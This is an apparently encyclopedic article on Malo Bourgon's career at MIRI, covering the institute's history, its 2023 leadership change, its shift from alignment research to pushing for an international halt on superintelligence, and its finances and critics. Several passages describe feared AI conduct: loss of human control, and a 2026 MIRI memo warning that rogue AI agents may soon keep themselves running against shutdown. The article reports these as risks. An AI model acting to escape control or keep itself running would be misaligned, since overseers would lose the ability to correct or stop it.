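# Malo Bourgon at MIRI: from operations chief to CEO

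## How Malo Bourgon came to lead MIRI

Malo Bourgon is the chief executive officer of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of artificial intelligence more capable than people. He joined in 2012, ran its operations for years and took over as its leader in 2023. By then MIRI had worked on the technical side of the problem for about two decades. Under Bourgon it has put most of its effort into persuading governments and the public to stop the development of such AI by international agreement until people know how to build it safely.

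MIRI is a small but influential organisation. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its biography *Malo Bourgon*, credits MIRI's research with helping to establish the field of AI alignment, and lists Bourgon as a member of its AI-NC3 executive committee (NC3 stands for nuclear command, control and communications). MIRI is also less isolated in its views than it used to be. In September 2026, the heads of leading AI laboratories together called for a pause in development and warned that the technology could escape human control, according to *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026), a Reuters article on BNN Bloomberg. A pause may be much less than the open-ended halt MIRI wants, but ten years earlier hardly anyone outside MIRI's circle was discussing either.

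Superintelligence, which MIRI wants to prevent for now, means AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), Bourgon told the interviewer Spencer Greenberg that comparing it to an Einstein among ordinary people understates the gap, which he sees as closer to that between a person and a mouse or an ant. He counts persuasion and strategy among the relevant abilities, along with science and engineering. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction first posted on MIRI's website, uses a similar definition and adds military and economic capacities to the list.

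Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. Bourgon says this is difficult because developers grow modern AI systems through training and understand little of what goes on inside them. Developers can correct bad behaviour they notice, but they cannot yet look inside a model to check which goals it has picked up, so a system that behaves well may only appear safe. Bourgon thinks this uncertainty is tolerable today because current systems are not very powerful. With a superintelligence, it could lead to loss of control, meaning that humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that pursues its own goals. Bensinger and colleagues expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods.

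### MIRI before 2023

MIRI started out with nearly the opposite of its current aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. By his own account, he believed at the time that faster AI development would be beneficial.

Yudkowsky had published a document called "The Plan to Singularity" that January. Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) says the founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. In Bourgon's account, Yudkowsky then examined that assumption and concluded he had been completely wrong, and MIRI turned to the alignment problem around 2003. The turn was probably more gradual, since the institute's early tax forms gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according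 to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an online chronology from Timelines. "Friendly" was then the word for what people now call aligned.

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built communities. It ran an annual conference called the Singularity Summit, and Yudkowsky started LessWrong, a forum on rationality that became a source of recruits. Singularity University acquired the conference at the end of 2012, and the institute renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. That April the executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, announced that MIRI would put less effort into public outreach and more into mathematics, a shift that Bourgon would reverse ten years later.

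The mathematical work, called "agent foundations", was about how an idealised reasoner should make decisions and reason about itself, and whether it could be built to accept correction. Nate Soares, a former Google software engineer, was the main author of most of that research agenda and succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015.

In 2017 MIRI began a more engineering-heavy programme and kept most of it secret. Nearly all modern AI learns by gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a network a little at a time to reduce its errors. The method works, but the finished network is very hard to understand. Soares and his colleagues hoped to find other ways to build capable AI that would make its thinking transparent and make it possible to align.

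By December 2020 Soares had lost that hope. He wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky believed in it enough to keep it as their main effort. He could not tell whether the cause was the execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Speed also mattered, because he thought alignment researchers were working to a deadline and that it was better to abandon work that was going too slowly. Some staff left and others tried to rescue parts of the programme. MIRI's research leaders had no project ready to replace it, and they were just as pessimistic about most of what other groups were trying.

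A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, later said the institute's failed research push was the right bet but produced essentially nothing. The employee dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so the remark may refer to the end of the programme or to the search for a replacement.

### Twelve years in operations, more or less

Bourgon worked on the operations side from early 2012 to early 2023, about eleven years. He had studied electrical, software and systems engineering at the University of Guelph in Ontario. His interests then included climate change, and for his master's degree he worked on a way to detect inefficient electric motors to reduce waste. He joined MIRI shortly after finishing the degree.

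Bourgon's first title, program management analyst, understated his role. MIRI (2016) announced his promotion to chief operating officer on 30 March 2016, and in the announcement Soares listed what he had been doing. Bourgon had coordinated the first research workshops, set up the recruitment pipeline, and worked out an immigration process that let MIRI hire researchers from abroad. He was also responsible for nearly every system or piece of software in the office, either alone or with Alex Vermeer, a friend from Guelph. Soares wrote that Muehlhauser had supplied the vision that turned MIRI into a mature research organisation, and that Bourgon had largely carried it out.

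MIRI's part in SV Gives, a 24-hour fundraising drive in 2014, gives a sense of how Bourgon worked. The drive offered participating charities matching funds and hourly prizes, but nobody knew how many donations it would take to win a given hour's $2,000. Bourgon explained on LessWrong that MIRI would therefore concentrate its donors in a few hours instead of spreading them evenly, since he would rather win a few hours by a wide margin than narrowly lose them all. MIRI received $171,575 in donations and prizes, at least $61,330 of it from outside its usual donors.

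As chief operating officer, Bourgon was second-in-command. He supervised the operations staff, planned events, managed the finances, oversaw internal systems, and helped Soares with strategy and outreach. He had also begun to represent MIRI in meetings with philanthropic organisations, government agencies and AI companies, which is now part of his job as CEO. The tax filings collected in Siviq's *Malo Bourgon* list him as "COO/Treasurer" for every year from 2016 to 2022. He also wrote the posts for MIRI's 2018 and 2019 fundraisers.

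By the time of the pandemic, Bourgon's role had broadened considerably. In March 2020 MIRI moved much of its work out of Berkeley to more rural areas, and Bourgon acquired and set up a country residence for all staff who wanted to avoid cities. The relocation and other precautions were the main reason MIRI spent slightly over $7.4 million that year rather than the $6.8 million he had estimated. Many of the researchers liked living and working together, which gave them quicker feedback on ideas and led them to change course more often.

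Bourgon reported all this in the 2020 strategy update, which MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) records that he wrote. The biggest change of course that he attributed to the new way of working was the decision to move away from the 2017 research programme. Bourgon, then operations chief, told donors Soares's verdict on the research, explained the budget and announced that MIRI would hold no formal fundraiser that winter because its plans were not solid enough to make a case for.

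Bourgon said that over those seven years he took on more and more of what a chief executive does at most organisations, but that Soares was "definitely still the one in charge".

### The change of 2023

MIRI tried out the new arrangement from February 2023, made it official in June and announced it in October. Gretta Duleba, the new communications manager, wrote the announcement with help from Bourgon and a colleague.

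Bourgon became chief executive officer, with much more authority to make decisions and more responsibility for steering the organisation. Heads of American nonprofits usually call themselves "executive director", as Soares had, but MIRI reserves the word "director" for members of its board. Bourgon, unlike Soares, was not on the board, so his title was CEO.

Soares moved to the new post of president and kept his board seat. Duleba described his role as central to guiding MIRI and setting its vision and strategy. Yudkowsky, already on the board, replaced Edwin Evans as its chair, and Evans stayed on as a member. Duleba said the title would reflect the great weight Yudkowsky's views already carried in MIRI's strategy. Vermeer, who had been running the operations team for some time, became chief operating officer, and Jimmy Rintjema became chief financial officer.

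As CEO, Bourgon still answered to the board, which included his two most prominent colleagues. The board of an American nonprofit appoints its chief executive and can dismiss them. But he had room to act on his own initiative. He hired for the new communications effort, for instance, and wrote that approaching Duleba about the work had been his idea, not Yudkowsky's.

The three men openly disagreed about which technical directions were most promising. The board gave each of them his own budget to fund technical research, on top of the research that MIRI paid for as a whole, so they did not have to agree. Spreading bets this way is sensible when past favourites have failed, but it also meant that the new chief executive did not control all of the institute's research spending.

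Duleba did not describe the disagreements. According to a footnote in the *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, Soares and Yudkowsky both thought that humanity should find ways to make people smarter before attempting technical alignment. Others at MIRI had varying degrees of hope in that idea.

### Why Soares stepped aside, and the question of morale

Soares called the change "in large part an enshrinement of the status quo". He wrote in MIRI's announcement that Bourgon had been running MIRI well day to day for many years. He added that morale had been low in recent years and that he, at least, had not seen many hopeful paths ahead. He said this had changed somewhat over the previous year or so, because wider awareness of AI had opened social and political possibilities, and he thought Bourgon was better placed than he was to use them.

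A reader on LessWrong saw a tension there. If morale was low, why treat that as a reason to keep the status quo?

Bourgon answered in the comments. He wrote that people at MIRI were on average pretty pessimistic about humanity's chances, and that the situation had felt increasingly dire to most of them. Soares and Yudkowsky had lost hope in the research they cared about most and had found nothing to replace it. Both showed their despair openly, and so much of it coming from the chief executive and the founder at once had been rough for MIRI. The status quo Soares had mentioned was the work Bourgon was already doing, but Soares had remained in charge and so had shaped the culture and the story people at MIRI told themselves. Bourgon thought he was better than Soares at some parts of managing people, and hoped he could "rally the troops" in a way that Soares had not.

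This resolves the apparent contradiction, because the division of labour would stay roughly the same while the person setting the tone changed. The change of leader is less convincing as a cure, since a new chief executive could do little about the failed research or the grim outlook, and the two people whose despair Bourgon described both kept senior posts.

The discussion continued for a while without Bourgon. One commenter was surprised to hear of despair being shown so openly, and argued that organisations normally do better with good morale, so MIRI needed some special reason to think otherwise. Another replied that Soares and Yudkowsky showed despair because it reflected what they believed. The second commenter was defending their sincerity, but did not address whether showing despair helped anyone at MIRI to work. On that question, Bourgon had in effect already sided with the first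 commenter.

The two men's accounts are consistent, though Soares focused mostly on politics and Bourgon on the mood in the office. Both were writing publicly about a close colleague, which tends to make people polite. Bourgon's remarks about despair are more believable because they are not especially polite.

### Who holds which post in 2026

MIRI's *Our Team* page from late 2024 and the 2026 version, *Team*, both list Bourgon as chief executive and Soares as president. On the 2026 page, Vermeer and Rintjema also keep the posts they took in 2023. MIRI's current biography of Bourgon, *Malo Bourgon*, says simply that he leads the institute. Soares was still president in late October 2026, when Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions Over Fears AI Could Wipe Out* (2026) reported on his views. The staff list no longer includes two of the senior hires of 2023, Duleba and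 Lisa Thiergart, who had come in to manage research.

Bourgon still has no seat on the board. Its five members in 2026 are Soares, Yudkowsky, Evans, Blake Borgeson and Anna Salamon, so Soares and Yudkowsky cannot outvote the rest by themselves. It is unclear whether Yudkowsky still chairs the board. The board list names no chair, and both that list and his MIRI biography, *Eliezer Yudkowsky*, give his title only as "Co-Founder". The late-2024 page also called him that, a year after he became chair, so the title is weak evidence that he has stepped down as chair.

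## Why MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research

In January 2024, about three months after MIRI announced its new leadership, Bourgon published the reasoning behind its change of strategy. He wrote mostly as "we", after comments from Soares, Duleba and four other colleagues, so the argument is MIRI's as much as his own. He argued that alignment research would probably not succeed in time, but that in 2023 governments and the public had proved more open to hearing about the danger than MIRI had expected. He concluded that an international halt, though still unlikely, had become the best plan left.

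### The argument for the change

Bourgon was pessimistic about research because of what he described in MIRI's update as a vast gap between what people know about aligning a smarter-than-human system and what they would need to know. He wrote that researchers, including those at MIRI, had made little progress relative to the need, and that most of the field worked on questions other than the core difficulties or assumed those difficulties away.

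He also thought time was short. In autumn 2023 MIRI polled most of its researchers on when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people in every area. The median answer was 9 years, or about 2032. The mean was 14.6 years, pulled up by one researcher who said 52, while the majority said less than ten. People who choose to work at MIRI are not a random sample, so the poll is better evidence of what MIRI believed than of when AGI will arrive. Whether alignment will come too late also depends on how long it takes, and Bourgon gave no figure for that. In a remark that a commenter copied into the LessWrong discussion of MIRI's update, Yudkowsky doubted that civilisation as it stands would solve alignment with 30 to 50 years of hard work.

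OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made the outlook worse. They were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected, and led some to suspect that developers could reach dangerous AGI with few or no new ideas about algorithms. But Bourgon credited the release of ChatGPT with making many groups more willing to discuss human extinction.

MIRI had long expected little from the public. According to a staff member writing on LessWrong in late 2023, the prevailing view had been that talking about how powerful AI could become would only excite people into building it faster. MIRI had also often failed to persuade people in the technology industry, and had generalized too much from those failures.

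In February 2023, Yudkowsky gave an interview to the podcast Bankless, and in March he called in TIME magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large new training runs. The article was TIME's most visited page for a week, and MIRI was pleasantly surprised by the reception of both. Bourgon also thought that public statements by Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, had been pivotal. He thought the same of a one-sentence statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed it, along with hundreds of scientists and public figures. Bourgon's own part in a Senate forum that year also showed how far the discussion had come.

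All this is good evidence that people were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would support a halt. Page views include opponents as well as supporters, and the company heads who signed the statement kept building the technology. However, the Existential Risk Observatory, which studies how to communicate such risks, told MIRI on LessWrong that it had measured the TIME article's effectiveness and found the numbers "actually pretty good".

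Until then MIRI had put more hope in a technical solution, despite poor progress, because a worldwide halt seemed so obviously hard to negotiate and enforce. It had since become less hopeful about research and more hopeful about politics. Bourgon still called policy efforts "very unlikely to save us", but justified them by saying that every other plan he knew of looked worse. He added that if AI caused a major disaster that humanity survived, early policy work might give alarmed governments precedents to build on. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the organization had become less hopeful about alignment and somewhat more hopeful about agreements between governments.

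The argument is that a halt has better odds than the alternatives, so showing that a halt is unlikely does not refute it. A critic has to point to a plan with better odds, and several of Bourgon's critics defended research as such a plan.

### Three objectives and a fallback

Bourgon set out objectives for MIRI's work in policy, communications and research. In policy, MIRI would try to make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood the technology far better and could keep it out of malicious or careless hands. In communications, it would explain its view of the situation to a broad audience, especially where this might make an awkward subject normal to discuss. Its research would cover technical alignment and studies that would help the other two efforts.

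The communications work served the policy goal, and Bourgon said both would likely rank above research, though he still planned to expand the research team. By May, MIRI was firmer about the order and described itself as putting policy, communications and "technical governance research" ahead of technical alignment.

If governments lacked the will to impose a halt, MIRI would ask them for an off switch, the legal and technical capacity to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. This is easier to ask for because a politician can support it without already believing that AI will kill everyone. Duleba later defined the off switch as international controls on compute (the computing power used to train and run AI) strong enough to halt any dangerous development, together with quick procedures for using them. That is still a large request, because governments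 would have to build much of what a halt requires before agreeing that they wanted one.

As a 501(c)(3) charity, MIRI may do only a limited amount of lobbying, and paid staff time spent on it counts toward the limit. The limit applies to pushing for particular legislation, so MIRI can explain the dangers of AI to the public much more freely than it can campaign for a bill. Bourgon wrote in the update that MIRI worked closely with organisations that were legally freer to do advocacy. In a late 2023 comment, listed on LessWrong under *All of Malo's Comments + Replies*, he said that he and a couple of colleagues had been working out strategy with groups more directly focused on policy.

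The law was only part of the reason for holding back. In the same comment, Bourgon said direct discussions with policymakers were pretty far outside MIRI's expertise, and he was unsure they should become an important focus. A reader suggested the usual workaround, setting up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, which has looser rules on lobbying. Duleba had already said MIRI was unlikely to create a policy division and that advising allied groups was a fair use of its resources.

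### Duleba's communications strategy

In May 2024 MIRI (2024) published a communications strategy by Duleba. Its aim was to convince the major powers to shut down worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day.

Duleba wanted above all to reach policymakers and their staff. She thought that addressing them alone would be expensive and probably insufficient, because some lacked the background to judge MIRI's claims. She therefore also wanted to reach their advisers, particularly careful thinkers with national security experience. She did not expect to win over a large majority of recognised AI experts, or think it necessary. The general public mattered because elected politicians want to please their voters. Most of the material for these groups would be introductory, but she did not want to give up on deeply technical readers, who were MIRI's most committed supporters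 and the only people able to hold its arguments to a high standard.

She planned to begin with durable material, such as a new website and a short book. People who first heard of MIRI through the news or social media would then have somewhere to learn more.

Several people had advised Duleba to be more diplomatic by staying close to accepted opinion, asking for what seemed achievable and building credibility for later. She declined, writing that many organisations already worked that way. People inside them often agreed with MIRI in private but said something milder in public, so no one was stating that position bluntly. She also thought that audiences recognise manipulation and have grown numb to it. Her main reason was that diplomacy could not produce strong enough laws. Politicians trade concessions, she argued, and this would leave a bill meant to keep humanity alive too weak to work.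 She thought they would hold firm only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children.

Duleba accepted that MIRI might lose invitations in the short term but expected it to keep a reputation for straight talk. Her case depends mostly on her argument about weak laws, which holds only if half-measures are nearly worthless. But MIRI also asks for the off switch, which is a half-measure, so in practice its position is a little more flexible than Duleba's reasoning.

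Duleba also listed work that her team would leave to others. It would not organise protests or grassroots campaigns, which did not suit MIRI's strengths, although some employees joined protests as individuals. It also would not focus on demonstrating frightening AI abilities. Duleba welcomed such work elsewhere, but thought that by the time anyone could demonstrate the most worrying abilities, it would be too late. Finally, MIRI would not try to make Yudkowsky more famous, because his time, energy and endurance were already a bottleneck and she wanted to find another spokesperson.

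When MIRI posted the strategy update on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter praised Bourgon's manner on the podcast Politico Tech as grounded and reasonable. The commenter hoped Bourgon could nudge Yudkowsky toward the same style, because they thought the TIME article had not sounded professional enough.

### Objections to the change

The first objection came from Lisa Thiergart, MIRI's research manager, who disagreed with the overall choice. Bourgon included her objection in a footnote to the update. She accepted a short-term push on policy and communications but thought that in the longer run research was what MIRI did better than others. She wanted MIRI to hire more empirical researchers and work on problems regulators would face, such as how to base safety standards on things they can measure. She thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and decision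 makers in AI companies were needed more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. She also expected influencing the companies and building scientific consensus to achieve more than regulation in the next one to three years.

Bourgon did not answer her in the update, though MIRI's later emphasis on technical governance research partly gave her what she wanted. Her doubts about quick success through regulation have held up so far, since governments have not agreed to a halt nearly three years later. Some supporters of the new strategy shared her concern about what MIRI was good at. One told MIRI that its big challenge would be whether staff hired for their technical knowledge and optimism about solving alignment could do policy and outreach.

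On LessWrong, the commenter aysja questioned the premise that research would come too late. By aysja's estimate, only about 10 to 20 people had formed original lines of attack on alignment, and many of them shared similar assumptions, so their efforts were little evidence that the problem was hopeless. Physicists of the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether, the medium that supposedly carried light, because they took absolute rest for granted. Progress came quickly once Einstein dropped that assumption. aysja thought alignment might likewise be solved within ten years and wanted more people to develop their own approaches, but still regarded policy work as an important bet.

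Bourgon called it a great comment and said he agreed with most of it, or at least sympathised, but he did not say which parts. This concedes less than it may seem to, because a breakthrough can be possible within ten years and still be very unlikely. The examples from the history of science also come from problems that somebody solved, so they give little idea of how often such breakthroughs arrive by a deadline. But aysja's point about the small number of attempts is good, and it weakens any confident claim that research has already been tried enough.

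Wei Dai, who has argued with MIRI about strategy since 2011, favours a pause but thinks MIRI is probably overconfident about how hard alignment is. Yudkowsky had told him that today's institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai answered that policymakers then could not tell whether Yudkowsky was right, so it made little sense to base the case for a pause on the difficulty of alignment. He argued that if the field then made progress, or merely seemed to, MIRI could lose so much credibility that nobody would listen to its other warnings, and everyone else who called for a pause might suffer by association.

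Dai would rather give several reasons for a pause, including that people are not yet wise enough to be trusted with such power. He estimated about a one-half chance of losing most of the future's value through failed alignment, and about the same chance of losing it even if alignment succeeds. On these estimates, the case for a pause does not require alignment to be nearly impossible.

The commenter orthonormal replied that MIRI was right to say what it believed, and that people should trust it less if it turned out to be wrong. Someone writing for MIRI agreed, and added that policymakers can check fairly easily that alignment is unsolved and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but that it is harder to check that a solution is generations away. The same person warned that dwelling on the misuse of AI by bad people could encourage governments to race to develop it themselves. These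 are good reasons for MIRI to be frank, but they don't address how its mistakes might damage other people's credibility.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running collection of his brief posts, Dai also criticises early AI safety researchers for neglecting the possibility that alignment would need a long pause. He faults some of them for later changing their minds without admitting the mistake. Bourgon did at least say openly that MIRI had changed its mind, and why.

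Other critics thought the change itself was harmful. One commenter on LessWrong said that by "giving up" MIRI had severely demoralised many young people who might have worked toward a solution. Another, on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that MIRI would probably fail in politics and succeed only in putting people off technical research. Thoth Hermes, a LessWrong user, counted MIRI's giving up among ideas that were both wrong and harmful. He argued that MIRI should have concluded it was mistaken about something instead of deciding the problem was too hard.

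MIRI was still paying for alignment research, so "giving up" overstates what Bourgon announced, but it fairly describes how Soares and Yudkowsky felt about their own research. None of these critics gave figures for how many researchers had left the field or stayed out of it. One LessWrong commenter who replied to the complaint thought that MIRI should do what it believed would work, and should not trick others into attempting something it considered hopeless. The commenter had also found the change demoralising, but planned to keep working on the problem.

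## How the new strategy has been carried out since 2024

MIRI was still funding some alignment research when Bourgon announced the new strategy, but it soon cut back. At the end of June 2024 the Agent Foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left to continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had originally sponsored the team, had grown more pessimistic about its kind of work as AI improved. In an appeal to donors in late 2025, MIRI (2025) described what remained as "a small amount of in-house technical alignment research".

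MIRI hired mostly for two new teams. The Technical Governance Team studies how governments could limit AI development and verify that other countries keep to the limits. It started in early 2024 with Lisa Thiergart and Peter Barnett. Its first tasks included looking for weaknesses in AI companies' voluntary safety policies and answering consultations by American, European and UN bodies. Harlan Stewart, who had just joined to run MIRI's newsletter, wrote that the team hoped to have five to eight people by the end of 2024. Bourgon counted six in May 2026. The communications team had about seven full-time employees in late 2025, including Soares and Yudkowsky.

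The first year produced little that outsiders could see. When MIRI posted its end-of-2024 update on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader found it unusual for a yearly review to say so little about what the organisation had done. A member of the communications team agreed that it was light on details and thought it reasonable for donors to wait. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring, moving to a larger office and starting long projects.

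### The book

The largest of those projects was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares published on 16 September 2025. The book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. It reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. In a newsletter the following March, MIRI (2026) told its supporters that the book might never have made the list without their help, so the ranking partly reflects how well MIRI mobilised people who already agreed with it.

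Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and a retired three-star general endorsed the book, as did Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, whose politics differ sharply. By June 2026 it was available in seven other languages. MIRI does not expect to make money from it, since producing and promoting the book cost far more than it brought in.

Some reviewers told everyone to read the book and others dismissed it. Kraus (2025) reviewed it for Lawfare under the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Clara Collier complained in Asterisk that the authors had reached the same conclusions as in 2008, although AI now works in a completely different way. She added that today's systems learn from human writing, which might give them human values. A MIRI employee replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that the argument had never depended on how developers build AI, only on how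 powerful it is and how precisely they can set its goals. On the point about human writing, the employee referred readers to the book's long online supplement, where the authors answer objections chapter by chapter.

That reply explains why the conclusion stayed the same, but it also makes the argument harder to test, because few discoveries about present systems could count against it if the method matters so little.

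### Papers, memos and a daily news service

In May 2025 Barnett and Aaron Scher published the Technical Governance Team's research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They compared four ways the world might respond to advanced AI:

- Under "Light-Touch", governments leave AI companies mostly alone, much as they do now.
- Under "US National Project", the American government races to build advanced AI first and then takes control of AI development everywhere.
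- Under "Threat of Sabotage", rival countries slow each other down by threatening to disrupt AI projects.
- Under "Off Switch and Halt", countries together build the off switch that MIRI asks for, and later use it.

Barnett and Scher were worried about loss of control, misuse by malicious groups, war between great powers and permanent dictatorship. Light regulation does little about the first two. A national project still means racing toward a technology nobody can control, and it could start a war or give lasting power to whoever runs it. Sabotage might gain some time, but it could escalate, and it depends on each country correctly guessing what the others are doing. They preferred the halt because they thought every other course carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. However, they were comparing a halt that works with three alternatives that may go wrong. If countries agreed to a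 halt and then secretly broke it, the result could resemble one of those alternatives.

The team followed this with a draft agreement in November 2025 and six papers for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. MIRI admitted in its appeal to donors that most of the team's work had dealt with high-level questions. It wanted to give politicians something closer to finished legislation, including immediate steps they could take toward monitoring AI chips.

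The policy memos of 2026 are shorter and more topical. In one, Joe Rogero collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China has been willing to discuss international AI governance since at least 2017. After an OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry by itself, he wrote another memo explaining what this meant for AI capabilities. A third memo, listed among MIRI's updates, addresses the idea that a company could simply shut down a rogue AI agent, and warns that such agents may soon be able to keep themselves running. The memos on China and rogue agents respond to common reasons for thinking that a halt is impossible or unnecessary.

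MIRI also started AI StopWatch, a news and commentary channel that publishes seven days a week and has a podcast version. In *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026), MIRI said the channel would cover jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction, hoping that people who came for those subjects would become more open to MIRI's view of the long-term danger. AI StopWatch's *Against the AI framing multiverse* states this view openly and gives the channel's tagline as "Dispatches from a world racing to extinction." The writers are happy to help people who want to stop the AI race for other reasons, but say they try to call out bad arguments on their own side. They do not expect regular LessWrong readers to be their main audience.

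### The autumn of 2026

On 9 September 2026, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that he accused AI companies of racing toward AI that improves itself. The heads of AI companies and more than a thousand employees then called for a slowdown. MIRI responded with a post called "Meeting the moment", which opens with the statement that the global conversation on AI has begun. The post mentions these events and a series of incidents involving rogue AI.

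MIRI also began to advertise. Its campaign *Do not accept*, made with the agency Don't Panic, presents the risks of AI as terms and conditions that the public never agreed to. The campaign's website has a film and a petition. Bourgon said the aim was to let people see what companies were signing them up for, and say no. Duleba's 2024 plan had left grassroots campaigns to other groups, so a petition addressed to everyone was a departure from it.

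rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, noted that MIRI also planned to show the film in cinemas and put up advertisements in New York. rcc was glad that MIRI was spending money on this but doubted the film would convince newcomers. It does not define superintelligence, and it shows how terrible extinction would be without explaining why AI might cause it. Most people already agree that extinction is bad. Caleb Biddulph replied that many people respond better to an emotional appeal first and arguments later, and Seth Herd thought almost any advertising was better than none. rcc had no objection to emotion and wanted the film to connect it to AI, which seems a fair request of an advertisement about AI.

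### What Bourgon did himself

In late 2023, Bourgon described direct discussions with policymakers as pretty far outside MIRI's expertise. Two years later, he was one of the main people holding them. MIRI said that he, Soares and the governance researchers had done most of its work with policymakers and national security professionals. MIRI (2025) reported in its December newsletter that it was spending more and more time talking to policymakers in Washington. Bourgon also testified before a committee of the Canadian House of Commons in late November 2025.

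He also made more public appearances. In April 2026 he was due to debate Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, at Yale's Buckley Institute on whether to ban superintelligence. Ball's journey was delayed, so the organisers held a fireside chat with Bourgon instead. Buckley Beacon's *AI Safety Expert Argues Superintelligence Should be Banned* (2026) reported that he disliked the label "doomer", because the people who get it were often the first to notice the problem. In a Fox News segment that spring, he connected Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, to the wider dangers of advanced AI.

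Bourgon also sits on the AI-NC3 executive committee at the Institute for Security and Technology, a less visible role. The committee deals with the use of AI in nuclear command systems, which warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to nuclear forces. The risk is that AI, even without superintelligence, could mislead people or hurry them into a nuclear war.

### Money

MIRI had about $20 million in reserves in late 2023. A year later it expected to have $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had planned a fundraiser for the end of 2024 but put it off because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. Spending then rose from a projected $5.6 million in 2024 to about $7.1 million in 2025.

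By December 2025 MIRI expected to end the year with $10 million, or about 15 months' funding. Its central estimate for the 2026 budget was $8 million, and it wanted two years' worth in reserve, so it set out to raise $6 million. It planned to spend $3.2 million on outreach, $2.6 million on operations, and $2.3 million on research, which now mostly meant governance.

The fundraiser was MIRI's first in six years. It raised $3,402,437, including $1.6 million in matching funds from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). This was a little over half the target, but it was still MIRI's most successful fundraiser. Only $514,853 in donations had come in before Christmas Day. Of the about 350 donors, 195 were new, but returning donors gave 62 percent of the money, excluding the match.

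In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its fundraiser's original goal. Soon after, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. MIRI said that these gifts and the fundraiser together roughly tripled its reserves. With the $10 million it had expected to have left, the total is about $26 million, enough for a little over three years at the planned rate of spending. About 60 percent of the new money came from Moskovitz, so the improvement in MIRI's finances is better evidence of his opinion of the strategy than of its general appeal to donors.

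### Does the strategy work?

During the December fundraiser, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked MIRI for a list of its recent outputs and what they had cost. The reader suspected that there wasn't one because MIRI kept dangerous research secret. An employee replied that the main reason was that MIRI wants to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without having to justify every one in detail. The employee wrote that donors who want to buy a specific, measurable result should give MIRI less.

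The reader then asked which projects had succeeded, how MIRI could tell, and what past work showed about the team's ability to carry out its next project. The reader pointed out that other charities with changeable plans manage to answer such questions. The employee, speaking only personally, called the early Agent Foundations research and the book "slam dunks" and the failed research push a good bet. The employee said that projects went better when someone with a clear vision owned them, and that small, clear projects succeeded more often than large, vague ones. The employee also said that MIRI decided whether an idea was worth doing before looking for the money, and could not offer past projects as a guide to future ones because MIRI intended to keep trying new things.

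The employee was candid but did not say what would count as success for the book. MIRI had acknowledged in 2024 that it was hard to measure how well its different channels worked, and in late 2025 it still wanted to hire someone to measure this.

Interviews with Soares and Yudkowsky have had millions of views, and a clip of a talk Soares gave at Harvard in March 2026 spread widely on TikTok. MIRI's message also reached people through *The AI Doc*, an outside documentary that sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days. Two MIRI staff members gave interviews for the film, and MIRI encouraged supporters to see it.

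The Harvard talk also produced some direct evidence about persuasion. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) compared 89 audience members' answers from before and after the talk to a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it.

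The talk probably changed some newcomers' views, at least that evening. But the audience had chosen to attend and was already worried. People answered again straight after the event, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Soares gave the talk and was one of the two authors. The drop among experts is too small to mean much, but it is a reason not to assume that informed officials would react as newcomers did.

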